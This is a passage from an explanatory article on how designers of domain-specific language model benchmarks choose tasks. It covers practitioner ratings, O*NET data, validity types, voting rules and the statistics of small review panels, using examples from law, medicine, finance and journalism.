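# Domain-specific language model benchmarks: choosing tasks by their practical value to practitioners

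## What is a domain-specific benchmark, and how are its tasks chosen?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines it as a combination of one or more datasets and a metric that a research community has adopted as its common way of comparing methods. A domain-specific benchmark tests language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks from the work of one field, such as law, medicine, finance or journalism. People in that field can use the scores to judge where a model might help them and how often it will be wrong.

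A benchmark covers only part of the work in a field. Its developers choose a few tasks, often from whatever is available, and the score measures performance on those tasks.

### The parts of a benchmark

In an invented example, a company's legal department wants to know whether a language model can help with contract review, which means reading a contract before the company signs it and reporting what it commits the company to. Two of the department's lawyers build a small benchmark with three tasks. In the first, the model reads a supply contract and answers a yes-or-no question about whether it renews automatically. In the second, the model picks from five options the clause that limits the supplier's liability. In the third, it writes a one-page memo advising whether to sign.

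A task is a kind of work together with its instructions. A test item is one instance of the task, such as a particular contract with the renewal question attached. The lawyers prepare 100 items for each of the two short tasks but only 20 for the memo, because memos take a long time to mark.

Each item in the short tasks comes with a reference answer that the lawyers accept as correct, but the memo has none. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building GenAI Benchmarks* that two legal answers can carry the same information in different words, so checking for an exact match is useless. The lawyers therefore write a rubric, a list of grading criteria such as three points if the memo spots the missing cap on damages and two if it gives the right notice period. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of law and finance questions, also uses rubrics, on a larger scale. Its 182 experts wrote the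 users' side of conversations with a chatbot, and after each conversation the expert wrote a rubric for the model's final response.

A metric turns the comparison into a number. The metric here is accuracy (the share of correct answers) for the short tasks and the share of rubric points for the memo. An aggregate score then combines the tasks, and the same answers can produce different scores depending on how the tasks are combined. Suppose a model gets 90 of the 100 renewal questions right, 80 of the 100 liability questions, and 40% of the rubric points on the average memo. The plain average of the three tasks is 70%. If the lawyers pool all 220 items and count each equally, the score is 81%, because the memos carry little weight. If they leave out the memo task, the score is 85%.

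*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds two things that are easy to forget because they are not in the data files: the phenomenon the designer wants to measure and the claim someone later makes from the score. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. In the legal department's test, the phenomenon is contract review, and the claim might be that the model can do the first reading of every supply contract.

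### Exams, existing datasets and real work

Domain benchmarks come in roughly three kinds, and the difference lies in where the tasks come from.

Some domain-specific benchmarks consist of exam questions. Medicine and law already examine their entrants, so a benchmark designer can reuse questions that experts have written and that come with an answer key. But examiners wrote these questions for human candidates. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on it is poor evidence of how well a model handles problems with large numbers. The answer format also matters. Guha and colleagues contrast a multiple-choice legal question, where the letter A earns full marks, with the written answer expected of a lawyer, which states the legal principle and applies it to the facts.

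Other benchmarks gather existing datasets, often made for another purpose, and convert them to a common format. LegalBench, a set of over 160 legal tasks, is partly of this kind, though lawyers and legal scholars also wrote new tasks for it. Reuse is attractive because expert data are expensive. CUAD, a real contract-review dataset, holds about 13,000 expert annotations on 500 contracts, and each annotation sorts a clause into a category, much like the liability task above. Guha and colleagues report that CUAD's student annotators each trained for 70 to 100 hours and that the dataset would have cost more than $2 million without volunteer labour. Reusing such a dataset saves that money, but the benchmark then tests only the part of contract work that the dataset's makers chose.

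The third kind builds tasks from real work products, meaning the memos, spreadsheets, plans and reports that professionals produce. Examples include OpenAI's GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that use software to carry out work in many steps) on tasks that must come from professionals' actual routines. *ProfBench* (2025) also aims to replace short exam-style answers with open-ended problems, in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Of the three sources, work products are the closest to the job but the hardest to get, partly because of confidentiality. Much of what lawyers write falls under attorney-client privilege, so a law firm can't simply hand it over.

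### Selection as a funnel

Whatever the source, designers narrow the choice of tasks in steps. They start with all the work in the field and gather a candidate pool, which is every task or dataset they consider. They then filter the pool to get the final set. The table continues the invented example, with a designer who now wants a public benchmark of contract work.

| Stage | Tasks left | What drops out | What practitioners can contribute |
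|---|---|---|---|
| All contract work | no one has counted | nothing yet | a description of the work |
| Candidate pool | 40 | negotiation calls that nobody recorded; privileged memos | tasks and documents of their own |
| Practical value | 25 | tasks that lawyers consider rare or trivial | ratings |
| Licence | 14 | datasets whose owners forbid redistribution | little, unless they own the data |
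| Gradability | 9 | tasks with no affordable or consistent way to mark answers | reference answers and rubrics |
| Difficulty | 6 | tasks on which every model does equally well | a check that the hard items are hard for a good reason |

A practitioner here is someone who does the work or did it recently. The most thorough way to involve practitioners is to consult them before any test items exist. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, did this with social workers in American schools, who use chatbots to suggest questions for their meetings with teachers. Their form for experts covers who would use the system and under what constraints, which ability the test should measure and what that ability consists of, and what every test item must contain and what may vary. It also has a place for a few realistic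 prompts. Six social workers revised a first draft of the answers until they agreed on every part.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, practitioners both propose tasks and check the finished versions. Of its 1,490 task instances, 960 were outside submissions and the project commissioned the other 530. After a first review, engineers turn a proposal into a working test. A committee of experts then checks that the reference output is correct, that the grading is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the task gives enough context to be completed.

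Stanford HAI's list of 46 quality criteria for benchmarks includes whether domain experts took part in development. Knowing which steps they took part in would be at least as useful. In the invented funnel, the lawyers' ratings remove 15 tasks and the three later filters remove 19. The lawyers may have had no say over most of those 19.

If every filter is a fixed pass-or-fail test, the order of the filters doesn't affect which six tasks survive. But if the licence check comes first, the lawyers never rate the datasets that fail it, so nobody finds out how valuable those datasets were. If a filter is relative, such as "keep the ten highest-rated tasks", the order can also change which tasks survive.

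Designers make a similar choice within each task, because the test items are a sample of all the items they could have used. Bean and colleagues distinguish several sampling methods. In random sampling, designers define the whole space of items and draw from it by chance. In targeted sampling, they define the space and pick items deliberately, for instance to get contracts from several industries. In criterion sampling, they keep the items that meet a stated rule, and in convenience sampling, they use whatever is at hand. Designers also choose whole tasks for convenience, and this has a large effect on which parts of a field they test.

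### O*NET, a list of the work

To see which tasks a selection process has left out, one needs a list of the tasks it started with. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls for a fine-grained classification of tasks before anyone evaluates models in fields like finance, psychology and education. Something close to such a classification already exists for occupations in the United States.

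O*NET is a public database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, it describes the tasks, the broader work activities behind them, the skills and knowledge they require, and the work setting. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the files with attribution. The current release, 31.0, came out in August 2026. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each for a single occupation. Most of the ratings come from people who hold the job, and the rest from occupational experts.

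O*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and has three scales, which O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* page explains:

- Relevance is the percentage of job holders who say that the task is part of their job at all.
- Importance is a rating from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important").
- Frequency is how often people do the task, in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

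A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0. All other rated tasks are "supplemental". A task that only 60% of job holders find relevant is therefore supplemental even if its average importance is 4.8. A benchmark designer who keeps only core tasks will lose some specialist duties that are very important to the people who have them.

The database can be used to measure coverage, the share of a field's listed work activities for which a benchmark has at least one task. If a field has 20 listed activities and the benchmark has tasks for 8 of them, coverage is 40%. But this figure is only as detailed as the list. The entry for lawyers in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* combines preparing, drafting and reviewing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts in a single task statement. On a simple count, a benchmark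 made up entirely of yes-or-no questions about contract renewal would get credit for the whole statement.

A task statement is also not a test item, because it has no input document or reference answer. The ratings describe people's jobs as they are, not which duties workers would like an AI system to take over.

### Four kinds of validity

Test theory, which developed in psychology and education, has terms for the ways that drawing a conclusion from a score can go wrong. Four of these terms matter for choosing tasks.

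Content validity is how well the tasks represent the whole area the test is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) contrasts covering the full scope with covering "only an easily measurable subset". If the legal department drops the memo task but still calls the result a contract-review benchmark, the benchmark has less content validity, because advising the client is a large part of the review.

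Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a benchmark asks whether contracts renew automatically, and all the contracts that do, but none of the others, have a clause headed "Renewal". A model could score 100% by looking for that heading. The score would be accurate, but it would be almost no evidence that the model can read contracts.

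Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble real use. The invented test supplies a clean text and a precise question, whereas a lawyer at work may get a scanned contract, two later amendments and an email asking whether there is anything to worry about. Before today's chatbots, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) argued in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that researchers on spoken and written commands to machines had built benchmarks for quantity of data at the expense of naturalness. Truong and colleagues divide the idea into whether real users would bring the situations in the items to the system and whether they would word them the same way.

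Criterion validity is how well a score predicts a separate measure of the performance people care about. The legal department could record how many minutes a senior lawyer spends correcting each model's reviews over three months. If reviews from higher-scoring models take less time to correct, the benchmark has criterion validity for that purpose.

Researchers disagree about how these types of validity relate. *Measurement Without Validity* treats content and criterion validity as parts of the evidence for construct validity, and Bean and colleagues also use construct validity as the overarching term. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, keep them separate, partly because a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be useful even if people dispute what ability it measures. Keeping them separate seems better for task selection. A designer can work on content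 and ecological validity while choosing tasks, by asking practitioners what matters and what looks realistic. Criterion validity requires an outside measurement, however carefully the tasks are chosen.

Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems is fair evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, for the contract benchmark, the claim that a model usually answers renewal questions about similar supply contracts correctly needs little evidence. The claim that it can review contracts needs much more, and the claim that it can do a lawyer's work needs more still. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

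A domain-specific benchmark tests only the tasks that remained after selection. Other work dropped out because nobody had recorded it, could share it or could afford to grade it. A claim about law or medicine covers that missing work too, so the question for any such benchmark is what anyone can conclude about work in the field from a score on the remaining tasks.

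## How do designers ask practitioners which tasks matter?

Designers involve practitioners in choosing tasks in four main ways. They ask practitioners to contribute tasks, to check a list that someone else has drafted, to rate the duties of their job before any test exists, or to rate finished test tasks. The later practitioners are asked, the less they can change. For example, a lawyer who rates finished tasks can say whether they are realistic but can't add missing ones, as a lawyer who contributes tasks can.

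Designers also differ in what they ask practitioners. A duty can be important but rare, or so tedious that people would gladly hand it to a machine. Reporters, for example, check reference materials such as books, news files and public records for the facts they need. Several benchmark projects dealt with fact checking in some form, and their methods led them to quite different tasks.

### Practitioners contribute tasks

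To start LegalBench, Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published 44 tasks and asked lawyers and computer scientists to add more. Anyone with relevant expertise could submit a task through the project's website. Each task needed at least 50 test items and ideally fitted IRAC, a framework that American lawyers use for legal analysis: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. The organisers kept tasks small so that a legal professional could build one in a few hours.

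The organisers of LegalBench asked for datasets that contributors believed would either measure an interesting legal reasoning skill or capture a practically useful application, according to *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023). They did not ask lawyers which tasks matter most in practice, and a task could qualify without being useful at work. One task, for example, is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay (an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts). Lawyers may find that reasoning interesting even if none of them would ever ask a model to do it. The organisers then checked submissions for legal correctness and validity as tasks, neither of which measures practical value.

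New submissions supplied only some of LegalBench's 162 tasks, which come from 36 collections of data. Others come from public datasets that the team restructured, or from datasets that legal scholars had labelled for earlier research but never released. The team turned CUAD, a public contract-review dataset, into 38 yes-or-no tasks, one for each type of clause. It turned MAUD, a public dataset of questions about merger agreements, into another 34. Together, these two datasets supply 44% of the tasks.

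Of the 162 tasks, 119 test the interpretation of legal texts and only 5 test the recall of legal rules. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues say the tasks lean towards contracts and interpretation because such documents are numerous and commercially important. That is a reasonable argument for including many contract tasks, but the exact number depends on how the team divided the data. If the team had made CUAD a single task with 38 possible answers, the share of contract tasks would have been much smaller, even if everyone's view of what matters in law had stayed the same.

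DOLOMITES, a benchmark of long writing tasks, is based on a more specific request. Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, in *DOLOMITES*, describe how they recruited 266 experts in 25 fields through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experts needed an undergraduate degree and at least three years' work experience in their field, and they reported both themselves. The researchers asked each expert to describe two writing tasks that they routinely do in their profession. The tasks had to meet five conditions:

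- The inputs and outputs are text only.
- Only an expert can complete the task.
- It needs no special equipment or software, apart from web search.
- An expert does it at least once every few months.
- It takes a substantial but limited time, from about half an hour to a few days.

The experts filled in a form with the task's objective, its procedure, what they usually start from and what they have to produce. They wrote as if teaching a beginner, and could add notes on common mistakes. The researchers then removed descriptions that broke the conditions, which left 519 of a possible 532. To turn these descriptions into test items, the team had language models draft examples from web documents. The experts who had described the tasks then corrected the drafts.

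These conditions require a task to be frequent, so they exclude a report that an engineer writes once a year, however important it is. They would also exclude some of a reporter's fact checking. Confirming the spelling of a name takes only two minutes, which is too short even if the reporter does it ten times a day. Checking an investigation's claims against public records would qualify, as long as none of the evidence is a photograph or a recording.

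Malaviya and colleagues then asked a second group about the tasks, with three independent experts from the relevant field for each one. The main questions were:

- How likely is an expert in your field to do this task?
- How complex is it?
- How much time does it usually take?
- Would experts find it useful if an AI system proposed a first version, possibly a flawed one, for them to check and improve?

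The second group judged that about 76% of the tasks were likely to be part of an expert's work. In about 62% of the answers on usefulness, the experts were interested in such an assistant, and in another 32% they were open to trying one. When asked about social effects, they thought it important to protect someone's anonymity, such as a patient's or client's, in about 58% of the tasks.

The 76% is a good result, but it also shows why a second opinion is useful. Contributors had all described their tasks as routine, yet their colleagues did not always recognise them as likely work. Some of the difference probably comes from specialisation, since a task that is routine for one physicist may be unfamiliar to another. The team had already settled on the 519 tasks, so the second group's answers did not affect the selection.

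### Practitioners check a list of tasks

An open call collects only the tasks that practitioners think to submit. Designers who start from a list of tasks can see which ones their benchmark is missing, but they depend on the judgment of whoever drafted the list.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) took this route with MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks. Their list has three levels. A category is a broad area of medical activity, such as clinical decision support. A subcategory is a group of related tasks within it, such as supporting diagnostic decisions. A task is a single action in delivering care, such as generating a list of possible diagnoses. The team took its tasks from a published review of how researchers test language models in health care, and one clinician helped reorganise them. The first draft had 5 categories, 21 subcategories and 98 tasks.

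The team then surveyed 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians first assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their assignments matched the team's. They then rated how completely the list covered routine medical tasks, from 1 (very few) to 5 (all), and the average was 4.21. They could also suggest missing tasks and better terms, and they left 107 comments. After revisions, the list had 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

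Bedi and colleagues read the 96.7% as a sign that the list captures how health professionals think about their work, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Some task names make the category obvious. "Scheduling Resources and Staff", for example, could hardly go anywhere but under administration. More importantly, the clinicians did not rate the individual tasks for importance or frequency. The list includes both checking drug interactions and collecting patient feedback, and the clinicians could have sorted them equally well even if one mattered far more than the other.

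The comments changed the benchmark more, since the list gained 23 tasks. But 26 of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford University, as did most of the team. They could all easily have missed a task that is common in a rural clinic but rare at a university hospital.

The team used the finished list to find at least one benchmark for every subcategory. It found 17 existing benchmarks, adapted 5 more from other medical datasets and built 13 new ones. Administration had too few, so the team worked with Stanford's hospital system on tasks such as sorting referrals. Without the list, the team might have missed this shortage. Still, covering every subcategory is a modest standard, because 15 of the 22 have only one benchmark to represent all their tasks.

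Finance practitioners helped to write the task list for *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025). Seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms identified common kinds of analysis that use public company filings. The team arranged these in nine categories, from simple retrieval, such as finding a company's revenue for one quarter, to comparisons of several companies over several years. The experts then wrote 537 questions with answers and worked solutions, and a different expert checked each one.

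Bigeard and colleagues say that the categories reflect both complexity and frequency in investment banking. The published list gives a difficulty level and a number of questions for each category ("hard" and 47 for financial modelling), but not how often analysts do those tasks.

The number of questions in a category cannot replace a frequency rating. The team calls some of the retrieval categories overrepresented and prefers a score that weights all nine categories equally, so the 102 questions on retrieving numbers count as much in total as the 34 on market analysis. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but it is also a judgement about what matters, and the team does not attribute that judgement to the experts.

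### Practitioners rate duties before anyone writes a test

Designers can also ask practitioners to rate the tasks themselves, then build tests only for those rated highly. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, did this on a small scale for journalism. They held a day-long workshop with 23 practitioners from American news organisations, universities and technology companies. Beforehand, they sent out a survey that listed a range of journalism tasks and values and asked how important it was to benchmark models on each, from 1 (not important) to 7 (important).

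This is a different question from how important the task is to journalism. Interviewing sources is central to the job, but a reporter who can't imagine using a chatbot for interviews might see no reason to test one on them. Another reporter might give fact checking a 7 because colleagues already use chatbots for it and nobody knows how often the chatbots are wrong.

The researchers combined the ratings with earlier research to choose six use cases: information extraction, semantic search (finding documents by meaning), summarisation, content transformation, background research and fact checking. They also chose six values, such as accuracy and transparency. Small groups then discussed each topic for 90 minutes, covering how they used AI for it and how they would judge the results.

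In the discussions, broad labels turned out to cover different tasks. Participants in the summarisation session said that length and audience engagement matter for a summary that readers will see, while bias and source attribution matter more for one that a reporter uses to research a story. The fact-checking group drew a similar line between internal and public use. Two people could therefore both give "summarisation" a 7 and have different tasks in mind. Many participants struggled to turn judgements about particular projects into general measures. Many also preferred a "cookbook" for running tests in their own newsroom over a shared dataset, and the researchers later built a prototype for information extraction.

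The ratings also depend on who is asked. The researchers deliberately invited people with experience of using or building AI tools for news. Only three of the 23 had "reporter" in their job title, and five worked at academic institutions. The others included engineers, editors and strategists. That is a good mix for a discussion about evaluation, but the group's average rating does not measure what reporters need.

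WORKBank, a database of workers' views on AI, partly avoids both problems. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) took narrower descriptions of work from O*NET and showed them only to people in the relevant occupation. They started with 2,131 tasks that workers can do on a computer and do at least once a month. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. Before rating a task, they had to confirm that they were familiar with it, and the survey asked them to consider how much they enjoyed it and whether they worried about their job.

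The researchers then asked workers, if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Workers answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). The researchers kept only occupations with at least ten participants, which left ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The average rating was above 3 for 46% of the tasks, but 4 or more for only 7%.

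People answer the question on the assumption that the system succeeds, so their answers reflect what they want rather than how much they trust today's models.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, used these ratings to build a benchmark for AI agents. The selection went in steps:

1. They kept occupations with an average delegation rating above 3.
2. They ranked those occupations by the total wages that American employers pay to everyone in them. The final list has 35 occupations.
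3. Within these occupations, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and that were "digitalizable, evaluable, and supportable". In other words, an agent can do the work on a computer, someone can grade the result, and the team can support the task with suitable material.
4. Experts sketched tasks based on these duties, and AI tools helped to expand the sketches into instructions, reference files and rubrics.
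5. An automated audit, a review by the experts and trial runs with several agents removed weak tasks. In the trials, the agents' attempts taken together had to satisfy more than 90% of a task's rubrics.

About 71% of the candidate tasks passed the final checks, and the benchmark has 130 tasks.

The first step can remove duties that workers badly want to delegate. Suppose an occupation has five duties rated 4.6, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.4. The average is 2.9, so the whole occupation drops out, including the duty rated 4.6, which would have been among the highest-rated in the benchmark. But a duty rated 3.1, only slightly above "moderately", can stay if the rest of its occupation scores well.

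The second step ranks occupations by total wages, which depend on pay and the number of workers, not on workers' preferences. A large, well-paid occupation therefore ranks above a small one whose members are keener to delegate. JobBench thus relies partly on economic value, although its designers present it as an alternative to benchmarks based on economic value.

Fact checking passed every step. Li, Feng and colleagues say that checking reference materials is the duty reporters most want to delegate, and they turned it into a large assignment. The agent must compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance and surveillance data. It must then find where readings exceed the limits, identify high-risk communities and assemble a package of editorial material.

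The reporters who answered WORKBank's survey had seen only a one-line description of fact checking. Their ratings are a good reason to build a fact-checking test, but they can't show that a particular test resembles the checking the reporters had in mind. To find that out, designers need to show reporters the finished task.

### Practitioners rate finished tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* includes this last step, although practitioners had no direct part in the first ones. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages whose work is mostly digital, which gave them 44 occupations.

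O*NET's ratings had a role in deciding which occupations are mostly digital. A language model labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its weighted total. To get the weights, the team divided each of O*NET's three ratings by its maximum and took the average:

score = (relevance ÷ 100 + importance ÷ 5 + frequency ÷ 7) ÷ 3

It then divided each task's score by the total score for all tasks in the occupation, so the weights add up to 1.

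In this formula, high frequency can make up for low importance. Suppose two invented tasks are each relevant to 70% of the people in a job. The first has the maximum importance of 5 but is done once a year at most (frequency category 1), so it scores (0.70 + 1.00 + 0.14) ÷ 3, or about 0.61. The second has an importance of only 2.1 but is done daily (category 5), so it scores (0.70 + 0.42 + 0.71) ÷ 3, also about 0.61. This does little harm when the formula is only used to decide whether a job is digital, but if it were used to choose test tasks, it would give a vital annual task the same priority as a much less important daily one.

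After choosing the occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Applicants went through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% went on to contribute tasks to the full set. These experts based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report or a spreadsheet. The experts also matched their requests to O*NET's tasks for their occupation, to help the set cover the range of work in each job. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

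Occupational experts then rated the tasks for difficulty, representativeness, time to complete and overall quality. Every task also went through at least three human reviews, and five on average:

- A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements.
- A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the information supplied.
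- A third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough.

Before these reviews, language models had flagged possible problems, such as missing files or a task that looked like it would take only five minutes. The experts could ignore the flags.

Most of this process improves tasks instead of selecting the ones practitioners value most from a large pool. A reviewer who finds a request unrealistic can ask for changes, and the task's author submits a better version. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it makes a high average rating less surprising than it would be for first drafts. GDPval's average of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness, for example, came after several rounds of revision.

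Rating tasks one at a time also doesn't show whether the set covers the whole job. If all 30 tasks for reporters were article edits, each could deserve a 5 for representativeness, because reporters do edit articles, but the set would miss most of the job. Matching tasks to O*NET reduces this risk, since it lets designers notice when a duty has no task.

Li, Feng and colleagues make a related criticism by comparing their water-quality assignment with a GDPval task that supplies a packet of sources and asks for one publishable article. In their view, that task skips the hard part of reporting because someone has already assembled the material. This is only one of about 30 GDPval tasks for the occupation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. But it shows how a reviewer can correctly call an editing task typical when nobody has asked about the checking that comes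 before it.

### Four questions about one duty

Raters in these projects answer at least four questions: whether a duty is important, how often people do it, whether a task is typical of the job and whether people want to delegate it. The table gives the answers of an invented city council reporter. Three of the answers are about the duty of checking reference materials. Raters need a finished task to judge typicality, so the fourth answer is about a task that involves comparing ten years of water-quality records.

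| Question | Her answer | Her reason | A test task that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it? (O*NET, 1 to 5) | 5 | one wrong accusation could bring a lawsuit | verify every claim in an investigation before publication |
| How often do you do it? (O*NET, seven categories) | several times a day | every story has names, dates and figures | confirm a councillor's title and latest vote |
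| How typical is this task? (GDPval, 1 to 5) | 2 | she has done something similar twice in her career | replace the water records with this year's city budget |
| How much do you want AI to do it? (WORKBank, 1 to 5) | 4 | searching old minutes takes time away from interviews | find every mention of one contractor in 400 pages of minutes |

All four tasks are fact checking, but a model could easily be good at one and bad at another. Confirming a title takes a single lookup, while vetting an investigation requires the model to notice which claims need support.

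Two reporters at the same paper would probably give similar ratings for a task's importance and frequency, but delegation is more personal. A colleague who does the same checks just as often might rate delegation a 1 because he finds his best stories by reading old records. WORKBank's survey prompts people to think about this kind of enjoyment before they answer.

Workers' reasons for wanting to delegate also suggest that they often want to hand over the duties they consider less valuable. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers gave freeing up time for high-value work as a reason in 69% of the responses with a rating of 3 or more, and mentioned that the task was repetitive in 47%. A benchmark that selects tasks only by whether workers want to delegate them may therefore leave out much of the work that practitioners consider most important. Designers can check for this because WORKBank uses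 O*NET's task descriptions, and O*NET has importance and frequency ratings for many of the same duties.

DOLOMITES and WORKBank ask similar-sounding questions about different uses of AI. DOLOMITES asks about the usefulness of a first draft that an expert will correct, whereas WORKBank asks about a system that does the whole task. A reporter might welcome a draft list of doubtful claims but refuse to let a model decide which ones are true. WORKBank separately asks how much people and AI would need to work together on a task, and in 45% of occupations the most common answer was an equal partnership. JobBench's selection rule uses only the delegation rating, and its agents work through each task without human input.

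Representativeness can mean two things. In DOLOMITES, experts said how likely someone in their field was to do a task, while GDPval's reviewers judged whether a task was typical of the occupation. A task that a few specialists do every week could score well on the first measure without being typical of the occupation.

The questions designers should ask depend on what they want to claim from the score. To claim that a model would save reporters time, they need to know which checks are frequent and which ones reporters would hand over. If they want to claim that a newsroom can rely on the model, they need importance ratings, including ratings for checks that come up only once a year.

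## How do ratings decide which tasks stay, and can they be trusted?

Practicality ratings don't choose tasks by themselves. A designer also needs a rule that turns several people's ratings into a decision, and different rules can keep different tasks. In this invented example, five lawyers rate three contract tasks for usefulness at work, from 1 to 5:

| Task | Ratings | Mean of at least 3.5 | Majority gives 4 or 5 | Everyone gives 4 or 5 |
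|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supply contract | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | stays (4.0) | stays | stays |
| Check a patent licence | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | drops out (3.4) | stays | drops out |
| Format a signature page | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | stays (3.8) | drops out | drops out |

Three of the lawyers handle patents and gave the patent task top marks, but the other two never see a patent, and their ratings of 1 pull its mean below the cut-off. The signature page task stays above the cut-off because two high ratings raise its mean, although the majority rated it middling. Requiring unanimity keeps only the task that nobody objects to, so it is a poor rule for a designer who wants specialist work in the benchmark.

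### Votes and scores in two benchmarks

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, chose tasks by vote. Their benchmark tests AI agents on long office jobs involving documents, spreadsheets and slides. Practitioners proposed 1,715 tasks from their own workplaces, and the selection then went in steps:

1. Experts kept 595 tasks that met a real office need and had a clear description and a clear deliverable.
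2. Three senior experts independently judged whether each task was non-trivial, long, and feasible for a person under normal working conditions. A task needed two of the three votes, and 282 passed.
3. The team chose 100 of these, rewrote the instructions to remove private details and rebuilt the input files with help from language models.
4. In a final review, all three experts had to agree that a task posed no privacy risk, could run normally and still looked like real office work.

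Fewer than 6% of the proposals were kept, but the selection was not a strict test of practical value. Only the first step dealt with practical need, and it established only that some need existed. The experts did not vote on how important a task was or how often people do it. A report that an office needs every morning but that takes 15 minutes to write would probably fail the second step for being too short.

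The two voting rules suit the questions they settle. Whether a task is long or non-trivial is a matter of degree, and one of the three experts may have an unusual standard, so one vote shouldn't decide it. For privacy leaks, a single objection should be enough to exclude the task, because one reviewer may notice a client's name that the other two missed.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, used scores on several dimensions instead. Their 106 tasks require agents to work in business software, such as accounting systems and customer databases. A language model drafted the tasks, and experts criticised and revised them until each one passed or dropped out. Only 45% of the candidates survived. For tasks without images or other media, reviewers gave 1 to 3 points for each of six qualities:

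- Professionalism: the task needs real knowledge of the field.
- Naturalness: a practitioner would plausibly move between these applications.
- Dependency: later steps need the results of earlier ones.
- Verifiability: every checkpoint has an exact expected value.
- Coherence: the steps form a single business story.
- Complexity: the length comes from business decisions rather than repetitive data entry.

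Reviewers also flagged three common faults. Some tasks end by adding a summary to a customer database just to involve another application. Others combine unrelated steps in different applications. Still others have instructions so detailed that following them becomes the main difficulty.

Scoring each quality separately shows the task's author what to fix, which a yes-or-no vote does not, but adding up the scores can hide a serious weakness. A task with 1 for professionalism and 3 for everything else gets 16 points out of 18, the same as a task with 2 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 3 for the rest. Shi and colleagues publish the scoring guide but no pass mark, so it is unclear whether the first task would have stayed. A minimum score for each quality would make this clear.

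The choice of qualities also affects which tasks are flagged. An office manager may book a room, pay an invoice and update a staff record in one morning. This is ordinary work, but as a test task it would score 1 for dependency and be flagged, because the steps could come in any order. Professionalism, naturalness and coherence all concern realism, but none of the six qualities measures how often practitioners do the task or how much it matters to them.

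### What a small panel can tell

A panel is a small sample of a profession. Suppose 70% of practitioners would approve a certain task, and a designer picks three practitioners at random. The probability that all three approve is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The probability that exactly two approve is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44%, since any of the three could be the one who objects. The task therefore has a 78% chance of passing if two approvals are enough, but only a 34% chance if the vote must be unanimous.

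If the pool held 100 tasks with this level of support, the two-of-three vote would lose about 22 of them and the unanimous vote about 66. The lost tasks would be no worse than the others. They would just have met the wrong reviewers. The same calculation gives these chances of passing for other levels of support and for a panel of ten:

| Practitioners who would approve | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | At least 6 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 |
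|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 38% | 1% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% | 85% | 15% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% | over 99% | 74% |

A larger panel separates strong tasks from weak ones better than a panel of three if a task needs only a majority of votes to stay. Requiring near-unanimous support from the larger panel mostly removes more tasks, including many with solid support.

These figures hold only if the raters judge independently and each task is voted on only once. Three colleagues from the same office will often approve the same tasks, so their votes provide less information than votes from three people with different employers. Repeated voting also raises the pass rate. If a task with 70% support fails a unanimous vote and goes to three new reviewers, its overall chance of passing rises from 34% to 57%, even if the task is unchanged. In SaaS-Bench, many tasks went through two or three rounds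 of review. Most of them presumably improved, but the extra rounds would have raised their chance of passing even without improvement.

### The content validity ratio

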